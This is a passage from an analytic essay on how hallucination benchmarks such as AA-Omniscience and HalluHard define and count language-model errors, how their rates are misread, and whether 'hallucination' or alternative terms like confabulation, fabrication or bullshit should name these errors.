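The origin can also affect how easily a reader notices the error. Someone who looks up a learned falsehood may find other websites that repeat it, whereas a search for an invented book will usually find nothing. But a reader who believes a false answer is equally misled whatever its cause. Ravichander and colleagues point out that nonexistent software packages can be a security risk, because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models tend to invent. A programmer who installs that code faces the same harm whether the model copied the name from someone's private project, failed to recall the right one or made it up.

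## Whether the choice of standard changes how models compare

If every standard ranked models in the same order, someone choosing a model could use any leaderboard. Models ranked similarly on SimpleQA and the short HalluLens questions, but both sets of questions come mainly from Wikipedia, so the rankings were unlikely to differ.

Other benchmarks rank the same models differently. The choice of standard is only one possible reason, because benchmarks also differ in how hard their questions are, whether they let models search the web, and how they score abstentions.

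### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of specialist knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The tested models answer without documents or a search engine, and are told in the prompt that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer.

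Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that gives no figure and expresses uncertainty counts as not attempted.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main scores are:

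accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

All three are based on whether answers are true, but the hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator. It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one, which differs from how often it is wrong overall.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with no partially correct answers:

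| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong | 45 | 12 |
| Abstained | 5 | 48 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 45/50 = 90% | 12/60 = 20% |
| Wrong, of questions attempted | 45/95 ≈ 47% | 12/52 ≈ 23% |
| Net score | 5 | 28 |

X leads on accuracy, and Y leads on every other measure. Someone who can easily check each answer might prefer X, which gives ten more right answers. Y is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 0.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

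A third model might get 90 questions right and 9 wrong, and abstain on one. Its hallucination rate is 9/10, or 90%, the same as X's, although it makes a fifth as many errors as X and fewer than Y. The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, which become fewer and harder as the model learns more.

The first published results, four of which are in the table, show how much the denominator matters with real models. The second and fourth columns of figures are calculated from the published scores, and the last column excludes partially correct answers.

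| Model (November 2025) | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |

Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four. But when it does answer, it is wrong more often than right, and does about as badly as GPT-5. Opus had the highest net score of all 36 models tested, at 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the high rankings of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy.

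A model that declined every question would have had a net score of 0, placing it fourth, and a hallucination rate of 0%, the best possible. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this oddity in the net score. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

### The latest scores and how people misread them

In October 2026 the company moved to a version without the questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, though the models themselves have not changed. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between those two figures is the share of questions it got wrong, about 12%. That leaves about 9% that it answered only partially or not at all, so its hallucination rate is roughly 12/21, or 57%. (The published figures are rounded, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 51%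 to 63%.)

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Neither Google model is among the top three on net score, where third place has 64. Carbon's net score is therefore at most 64, which, with a hallucination rate of about 4%, means it answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. Fable gives more right answers than Carbon, which rarely gives a wrong one, so the two are a real case of X and Y.

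Carbon's hallucination rate is easy to misread. The 4.2% is the share of wrong answers among the questions that Carbon did not answer correctly. But a news article, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), reports that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", which most readers would take to mean that about one answer in 24 is wrong. Voss also places Carbon among the models that got at least 45% of questions right. If so, it gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of all questions (4.2% of the other 55%). If it got 66% right, it gave wrong answers to about 1.4%.

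The headline figure thus makes Carbon look roughly two or three times as error-prone as it was. The same misreading would exaggerate Fable's errors even more, because its rate of about 57% corresponds to 12 wrong answers in 100. A reader who compared 4% with 57% would conclude that Fable makes about 14 times as many errors, when the true ratio is probably between five and eight.

The article also lists the 4.2% alongside hallucination rates for summaries, as if they were comparable. A summary rate is the share of summaries that contain hallucinations about a document given to the model, so neither figure helps to interpret the other.

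arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains the rate correctly but misapplies it in the tagline, which says that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than GLM-5.2, based on rates of 86% and 28%. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions. GPT-5.5 would have made three times as many errors as GLM-5.2 only if the two models were equally accurate. If GLM-5.2 got 30% right, for example, it was wrong on about 20% of all questions, and GPT-5.5 made less than twice as many errors.

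### HalluHard and claims that need a source

AA-Omniscience rewards a correct guess as much as a correct answer backed by good evidence. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) instead require a model to cite a source that supports each factual claim. They share Bang and colleagues' definition of hallucination in principle, but they check citations because Wikipedia is an imperfect substitute for the training data. In practice, most of the benchmark therefore measures whether a model can show adequate grounds for its claims.

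HalluHard has 950 opening questions:

- 250 legal questions, mostly from an earlier study of legal research tools
- 250 questions based on research papers, half of them little-cited and half well known
- 250 questions based on medical guidelines
- 200 requests for help with code in four programming languages

A second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, so every conversation has three turns. To save money, the team ran 100 of the questions in each of the first three fields and checked up to five claims per reply.

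An automatic judge looks up the source cited for each claim and reads the full text where it can, including PDF files. The claim fails if the source doesn't exist, doesn't match the citation, or doesn't support everything the model attributed to it. In the team's example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the statement that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time.

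Under this standard, a true claim counts as an error if the model cites the wrong paper for it, or even gives the wrong year in a legal citation. A false claim can pass if the cited source contains the same error.

The team had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims about research papers. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of decisions about whether the source was real and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support, so the judge is almost as reliable as a person. Even so, small differences between models mean little.

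Programmers seldom cite sources, so for the code questions the judge instead looks for packages, functions and options that do not exist. A single invented one fails the whole reply. A model's overall rate is therefore an average of three percentages of claims and, for code, one percentage of replies. The code results come closer to a test of truth, because whether a function exists is a matter of fact.

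### What web search changes

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search. Each cell shows the hallucination rate without search, then with it.

| | Legal | Research | Medical | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% | 60.0% → 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

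On average, search halved the rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. But with search, Opus did slightly worse on code and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions. Both models date from late 2025 and their developers have since replaced them, so the exact rates are out of date. The results still show that search can help a strong model but doesn't solve the problem.

Search also reversed the order of the two models in all four fields. Without search, GPT-5.2 did better on the three kinds of question that require citations, and Opus did better on code. The gap on legal questions with search is under three points and may be noise, but the other gaps are large. A ranking made without search would therefore have misled someone who planned to use these models with search, even though the standard was the same.

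The benefit of search depends heavily on the questions. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA correctly when OpenAI published the test, while Fan and colleagues report 90% for a version of GPT-4o connected to a search engine. GPT-5 with reasoning and search reached 95.1%. A short fact on a web page is easy to find and copy. HalluHard's questions require details that may appear only deep in a paper or guideline, and a model that has found the right document can still describe it wrongly.

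For example, on research questions, search nearly eliminated citations that did not check out but left many claims that their sources did not support.

| Research questions | Source missing or wrongly cited | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |

Claude's claims matched their sources more often than GPT-5.2's, and Fan and colleagues think this is probably because the models cited different kinds of sources. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, and many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they retrieved. Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources. If so, part of Claude's lead came from citing sources it could read. This is useful to someone checking a claim but may not satisfy someone who wanted the latest research.

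### One model with error rates from 1% to 81%

Tests of summaries use the input as their reference. Vectara, a company whose software answers questions from documents, runs a well-known hallucination leaderboard based on such a test, and has replaced its original documents with a larger and harder set. The company calls its measure "factual consistency", which could mislead a newcomer, because the summary has to be consistent with the supplied document even if the document is wrong.

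Developers also publish error rates in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Fan and colleagues, citing OpenAI's card for GPT-5, report that the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate can be as low as about 1% on LongFact without web search. LongFact is the set of questions that Jerry Wei and colleagues published with their method for grading long answers. It mostly covers subjects that people have written about extensively online.

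GPT-5 has been through enough tests to show how far apart such figures can be. Its reasoning settings varied between them.

| Test of GPT-5 | Reference | What the rate is a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, no search | The world | Claims in long answers | About 1% |
| SimpleQA, with search | The world | All questions | At most 4.9% |
| Ding and colleagues' summaries | The input | Sentences | About 6% |
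| AA-Omniscience, no search | The world | All questions | About 49% |
| HalluHard, no search | Mostly the available grounds | Cited claims, or replies about code | 64.8% |
| AA-Omniscience, no search | The world | Questions not answered correctly | 81% |

The lowest and highest rates both come from checking answers against the world, so the choice of standard cannot explain most of this range. LongFact's subjects are well documented, whereas AA-Omniscience keeps only questions that current models find hard. A developer can choose a test that yields almost any rate and still honestly call the result "factual accuracy".

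Low error rates also make models harder to compare. Fan and colleagues consider SimpleQA nearly exhausted as a test of models with search, because about 3% of its answer key is faulty and the best scores are already close to the resulting limit of about 97%. When two models score around 95%, mistakes in the key may determine which ranks higher.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports separate scores in its FACTS tests for using a supplied document, recalling stored knowledge, searching the web and describing images, and also combines the four into one score. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest combined score of the 15 models in the table, at 68.8%. For someone who needs summaries of contracts, the score for supplied documents is more useful than the combined score, which a model can raise by knowing more trivia.

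### Which rankings change, and why

Four models appear in enough of these tests to compare their rankings. The two accuracy columns come from the first version of AA-Omniscience and from Kalai and colleagues' tests of their scoring rule, where the models received no penalty.

| Model | AA-Omniscience: correct | AA-Omniscience: hallucination rate | Kalai and colleagues: correct | HalluHard: hallucination rate, no search |
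|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | – | 71% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | 37% | 60.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | – | 79.5% |

The ranking of models can change with the standard. Haiku's hallucination rate is less than a third of GPT-5's on AA-Omniscience but about 15 points higher on HalluHard, probably because Haiku is readier to abstain. AA-Omniscience invites models to decline, and Haiku often did. HalluHard requires a full explanation with a citation for every factual claim, so a model can hardly answer without asserting something, and Haiku's more limited knowledge counts against it. Kalai and colleagues' argument that grading encourages guessing applies here, though on HalluHard the task encourages it too.

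When Fan and colleagues gave models 350 short questions, the models abstained much more often than they had in long replies. They abstained more often when a painting or paper was invented than when it was real but obscure, perhaps because a real work leaves a few traces in the training text that make a guess more likely. A company that tested only with invented things might therefore overestimate how cautious a model will be with its customers. This is consistent with Jung and Gonen's finding that models that abstain more on invented things also tend to abstain more on rare ones, because those models can still abstain less on rare things than on invented ones.

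Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly twice as many correct answers as Opus 4.5 in Kalai and colleagues' tests. On HalluHard the two are within two points of each other, and most of Opus's lead comes from the code questions. On the three kinds of question that require citations, they average 72.0% and 71.5%. One model can evidently recall far more facts than another and be no better at supporting its claims with sources.

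The standard may explain part of this, but the questions were also different. On research and medical questions, both models failed so often, around 85% of the time, that the test could hardly separate them. The legal questions left more room for a difference, but the models were about equal there too (46.0% and 44.8%).

The amount of reasoning can matter as much as the choice of model. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level tested. GPT-5.2's rate was slightly higher than Opus's without reasoning and 19 points lower with the most reasoning.

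The length of the conversation can also change the results. On the three kinds of question that require citations, models did worse in later turns, partly because they repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty citations in the first reply to a research question appeared again later. On code, error rates fell as the conversations moved from building a program to fixing one function. Benchmarks with only one turn per conversation cannot detect either trend.

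To isolate the effect of the standard, researchers have to apply two standards to the same outputs. HalluHard's results on research questions come close to this. When only a missing or wrongly cited source counted as a failure, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 with search had similar failure rates (6.4% and 7.0%). When the source also had to support the claim, 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims failed, compared with 29.5% of Opus's. The models, questions and access to search were the same, so only the criterion can explain why a near tie became a gap of 22 points.

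Neither of those criteria tests whether a statement is true. Some of the 51.6% may be correct statements that cite the wrong paper, and someone who cares only about falsehoods would want to remove them before comparing the models. In Ramesh and colleagues' small sample, people judged the same articles for both truth and support. The choice of standard changed how much better one model looked, but not the order of the models.

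## Whether one word should cover all these errors

Published error rates for a single model differ so widely that a "hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows what the test counted. Some researchers would keep the word but require anyone who uses it to state what the output is checked against. Others would give each kind of error its own name, or drop the word altogether.

### One definition with a stated reference

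Liu and colleagues think it is unrealistic to ban such a well-established word. In their view, the confusion arises because most definitions assume some source of truth without naming it. They ask researchers to specify three things before calling anything a hallucination:

- a reference world, which determines what is true for the task
- a view, which is the part of that world the model can see when it answers
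- a conflict policy, which is a rule for deciding between sources that disagree

Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown. The definition itself is short:

an output is a hallucination if and only if at least one of its claims is false

Their puzzle about where Sherlock Holmes lives shows how this works. The model is given the Baker Street passage in both rows of the table, and the rows differ only in the reference world and the conflict policy.

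| Reference world and conflict policy | Reply: he is fictional and has no real address | Reply: he lives at 221B Baker Street |
|---|---|---|
| The passage, which overrides outside knowledge | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| The real world, which overrides the passage | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |

A pupil answering a comprehension exercise needs the top row, while a tourist hoping to meet Holmes needs the bottom one. The framework doesn't determine which row to use, but two researchers who disagree will see at once why if they both fill in the settings.

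A model's view, meaning the information it is given, affects how to fix an error more than whether to call it a hallucination. Liu and colleagues call it a hallucination when a model names the wrong Nobel laureate, even if the model was given no documents. By the same reasoning, the outdated answer that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics is a hallucination if answers are judged against today's world. Giving the model a search engine would change its view and probably correct the answer.

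The definition counts only false claims, so it excludes some invented ones. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model invents a capital and a population of two million for Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film. According to an encyclopedia page in the input, Freedonia has no real capital, so the first claim is false. They mark the population as unknown. A reply that gave only the population would therefore not be a hallucination, even though the model invented that too. The definition also excludes Claim D, the made-up remark about the laboratory attributed to Marie Curie, because no record contradicts it, and many of the additions that summarization researchers have long called extrinsic hallucinations.

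A stricter reference world can close the gap. In their example of a company's earnings report, Liu and colleagues stipulate that the source article describes events completely, so anything it leaves out did not happen and every added event is false. Applied to the note about Curie, this rule would count claim D as false, but it would do the same to the true claim "she was born in Warsaw". "False" would then mean only "not in the document", which is the kind of confusion the framework was supposed to end. It seems better to report unknown claims separately.

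Liu and colleagues also answer the view that hallucination is mainly a calibration problem, in which models guess when they should abstain. They imagine an agent, a model that acts on web pages, whose internal picture of a page omits the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent might reply that it is unsure how to finish the task, which would avoid a false claim but still leave the task undone.

That is a good reason not to treat abstention as a complete solution, but it is a weaker reply to Kalai and colleagues, who set out to explain why models make false statements. The agent that abstains has not hallucinated by Liu and colleagues' own definition.

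Liu and colleagues want to exclude errors that arise because training rewarded a model for sounding confident when it was uncertain, but their formal definition can't exclude them. A wrong birthday is a false claim whether the model had learned the wrong date or was guessing. Someone who sees only the answer usually can't tell which, so the definition is easier to apply without the exclusion.

Checking claims against a reference works best in small, fully specified worlds. In chess, if a model claims that White can capture the black queen in one move, a program can check this against the board without a human judge. For open questions, Liu and colleagues accept that the reference will be limited and dated, such as a copy of Wikipedia, and that a score measures agreement with that reference.

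### A separate name for each fault

Bang and colleagues separate hallucination from factuality mainly because the two problems need different fixes. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* calls all confident wrong answers "hallucinations" but splits them into two types for the same reason.

The paper calls an error a "semantic illusion" if the model answers correctly when someone rewords the question without adding information. The name comes from a mistake people make when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They readily answer "two", though they know the ark was Noah's. An error is a "confabulation" if the model is confidently wrong under every wording tried. The paper does not count an error as a hallucination if the model is never right but expresses uncertainty at least once.

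The researchers then used two models to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The methods for reducing errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. The detection methods flagged expressions of uncertainty, which readers can already see, more often than confident errors. The best evidence that separate names are useful is that a single hallucination rate would have hidden both results.

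However, these names describe a test result, not necessarily its cause. Trying more wordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse. A model that always repeats the myth about Edison and the light bulb would count as confabulating, although it may have learned the myth thoroughly rather than filled a gap in its knowledge.

New names also don't settle what "hallucination" covers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* lists out-of-date knowledge as one cause of confabulation, so a confident answer of "Tokyo" could be a hallucination under its definition. Bang and colleagues use the same answer as an example of output that is not a hallucination.

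Reiter raises problems that affect any set of categories. One is that errors differ in severity. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly says the patient was vomiting, it could lead to the wrong treatment, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not. A system that hallucinates more may therefore be the better choice if fewer of its hallucinations do harm. None of the names proposed so far indicates how severe an error is.

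Vague words can also make it unclear whether a statement is an error at all, which has to be settled before anyone can classify it. Readers disagreed about whether a basketball report was right that a team's "frontcourt" did most of the damage, because some took the word to mean two players and others three. A travel guide might call an attraction "close" when it is 10 km away.

Reiter also describes a medical summary that reports both no family history of bowel problems and a father with colon cancer. One statement must be false, even if nobody knows which. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a checker who assesses each statement separately could mark both as unknown and pass the summary. The checker would have to treat the pair as a single claim to find the contradiction.

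### Words to replace "hallucination"

Defenders of the word "hallucination" have pointed to a real likeness between hallucinated perceptions and hallucinated text. Ji and colleagues explain that a psychological hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and that hallucinated text likewise seems to be based on a real context when it isn't. Both are hard to recognise at first.

Philosophers Markus Pantsar and Regina Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that calling these mistakes hallucinations is misleading. They say a metaphor should help people understand something new by comparing it with something they know. They object that researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are, that there is no evidence that chatbots have conscious experiences, and that hallucination is a fault of perception, while a chatbot's mistake occurs in producing language.

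Their first objection would also rule out "memory" and "attention", since researchers disagree about what these are in humans, yet computer scientists use both words without much trouble. The other two objections are more serious because people may take the metaphor literally. Pantsar and Fabry point out that most people understand that a thermostat has no real desires, but they may be less sure about a machine that converses.

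In psychology, **confabulation** means filling a gap in one's memory with something untrue, without meaning to deceive anyone. In a 2023 article that Pantsar and Fabry quote, the technology journalist Benj Edwards prefers this word because a chatbot also fills gaps with plausible text. The word fits invented court cases well, but not falsehoods that the model learned from its training text. Pantsar and Fabry add that human confabulation, in the sense closest to Edwards's, concerns events in a person's own past, and a chatbot has no such past.

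*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reports that about 40% of respondents in the survey by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues preferred the term "fabrication". United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'* suggests "data-driven fabrication", "model confabulation" and "factual inconsistency" to direct attention to the data and the design. "Fabrication" is clear when a model invents a book or a person, but it poorly describes an outdated donation threshold that the model copied correctly from an old web page.

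Bergstrom and Ogbunu (2023), in *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting*, proposed the word **bullshit** early on, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, developed the argument. They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition, in which a bullshitter is indifferent to the truth, whereas a liar cares what it is and tries to hide it. Hicks and colleagues distinguish "hard" bullshit, in which speakers intend to mislead people about their own aims, from "soft" bullshit, in which they don't. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because it generates statements that look like attempts at truth without any concern for truth.

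Hicks and colleagues also argue, more tentatively, that chatbots produce hard bullshit, because developers design them to seem like beings with beliefs and intentions. Pantsar and Fabry reply that this argument replaces the chatbot's intentions with those of its developers, and that there is no evidence that OpenAI set out to deceive people in this way. They also reject the label of soft bullshit, because its definition assumes a speaker with an agenda. Hicks and colleagues could drop that assumption and require only indifference to truth, but the definition would then seem to cover a stopped clock as well.

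A more practical objection is that "bullshit" covers too much. Scott Logic, which adopts the word, concludes that a language model "always outputs" bullshit, even when the output is true. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* prefers "hallucination" but uses it just as broadly, comparing a language model to someone who constantly hallucinates oases in a desert that sometimes contains them. Either word may describe how a model works, but someone correcting a chatbot's answer needs another word for the sentences that are wrong.

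The linguist Emily Bender and her collaborators prefer the term "undesirable output", according to Furze in *What are AI hallucinations?*. Pearson had already used it in the subtitle of his 2024 history of "hallucination". In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) explain that the wider aim is to stop describing software as if it were a person. They reject even "mistake", the word in Pantsar and Fabry's title. They worry that such language leads people to trust software too much and hides the responsibility of those who build and use it. Air Canada gave some grounds for the second worry when it argued, unsuccessfully, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

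"Undesirable output" is neutral, but it also covers insults, replies in the wrong language and essays that are too long. Whether an output is undesirable depends on what a user wants, much as Liu and colleagues' definition depends on a reference world, but the term doesn't require anyone to state what the user wants.

The table applies the proposed terms to four outputs. "Wrong" stands for the plain vocabulary that Pantsar and Fabry recommend, which also includes "inaccurate" and "factually incorrect".

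| Term | The Edison myth, learned in training | A wrong guess at a birthday | A lucky guess at a birthday | "Born in Warsaw", added to a summary of the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fabrication | No | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Confabulation (filling a gap) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bullshit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undesirable output | Yes | Yes | Depends on the user | Yes |

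Every term fits a wrong guess, so a writer thinking only of invented court cases will find any of them adequate. "Wrong" is the clearest word for a falsehood, but it can't describe a lucky guess, which is "stated without evidence", or a true addition to a summary, which is "unsupported by the document". These phrases are dull, but they are literal, and readers can see from them what to check.

How much harm the metaphor does is less certain. Pantsar and Fabry argue mainly from what the words mean, and an experiment would test their concern more directly. Researchers could tell one group of people that a chatbot "hallucinated" and another that it "was wrong", then compare how much each group trusted its next answer. Wording can affect such judgements. Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than "decision support systems".

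### Whether false outputs are abnormal

Scott Logic objects to "hallucination" and "confabulation" because both words treat a model's errors as abnormal. A picture falls off a wall when something that normally holds it up fails, such as a nail that bends. On this view, false or unfaithful output is more like rolling six sixes in a row, which can happen when nothing is wrong with the die and which no mechanism normally prevents.

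On this account, a language model's errors are like the sixes. Developers train it to produce plausible words rather than true ones, and an error often disappears after a trivial change to the prompt or on a second attempt. Scott Logic concludes that a model's hallucinations are "causally indistinguishable" from its other outputs. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* similarly stresses that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true.

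The argument is strongest for base models, which have not been trained to abstain. Kalai and colleagues prove that these models' errors are a normal result of pre-training.

The argument that invented answers have the same causes as other outputs is weaker for finished products. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit that makes it decline to answer. This circuit normally prevents invented answers, and researchers can identify how it failed when one appears. They could also produce or prevent such answers by changing the signals involved, which would be impossible if the causes were identical. United Nations University therefore goes too far in stating that these systems lack an inherent mechanism for saying "I don't know".

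*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* found that signals from inside a model were more informative about confabulations than signals from its output. An error that is sensitive to wording may still have an explanation, such as a failure of recall. Developers now reward many models for correct answers, so plausibility is no longer the only target of training.

But these mechanisms do not detect truth. The circuit in Claude, for example, responds to whether a name is familiar. Suppose a model guesses two people's birthdays and happens to get one right. There may be nothing inside the model that marks which guess is right, because that depends on when the two people were born. The same may hold when a model recalls a true claim, such as Curie's birthplace, and a false one, such as the Edison myth, if its training text repeated both many times.

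Scott Logic's claim therefore holds for lucky guesses and well-learned myths, but not for the difference between guessing and recalling a fact. The known internal differences correspond better to whether a model had grounds for a claim than to whether the claim is true. A word that implies a malfunction may suit an invented answer that the circuit for declining failed to stop, but not a myth that the model learned the same way it learned everything else.

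Even if true and false outputs always had the same causes, people would still need a word for the false ones. A weather forecaster uses the same method every day, and some of the forecasts are still wrong. Research into the causes of hallucination has also shown that different causes need different repairs, which contradicts Scott Logic's description of that research as "wholly in vain". Still, the company is right to warn against relying on a model for minutes or contracts in the expectation that the errors will soon disappear, whether or not those errors count as abnormal.
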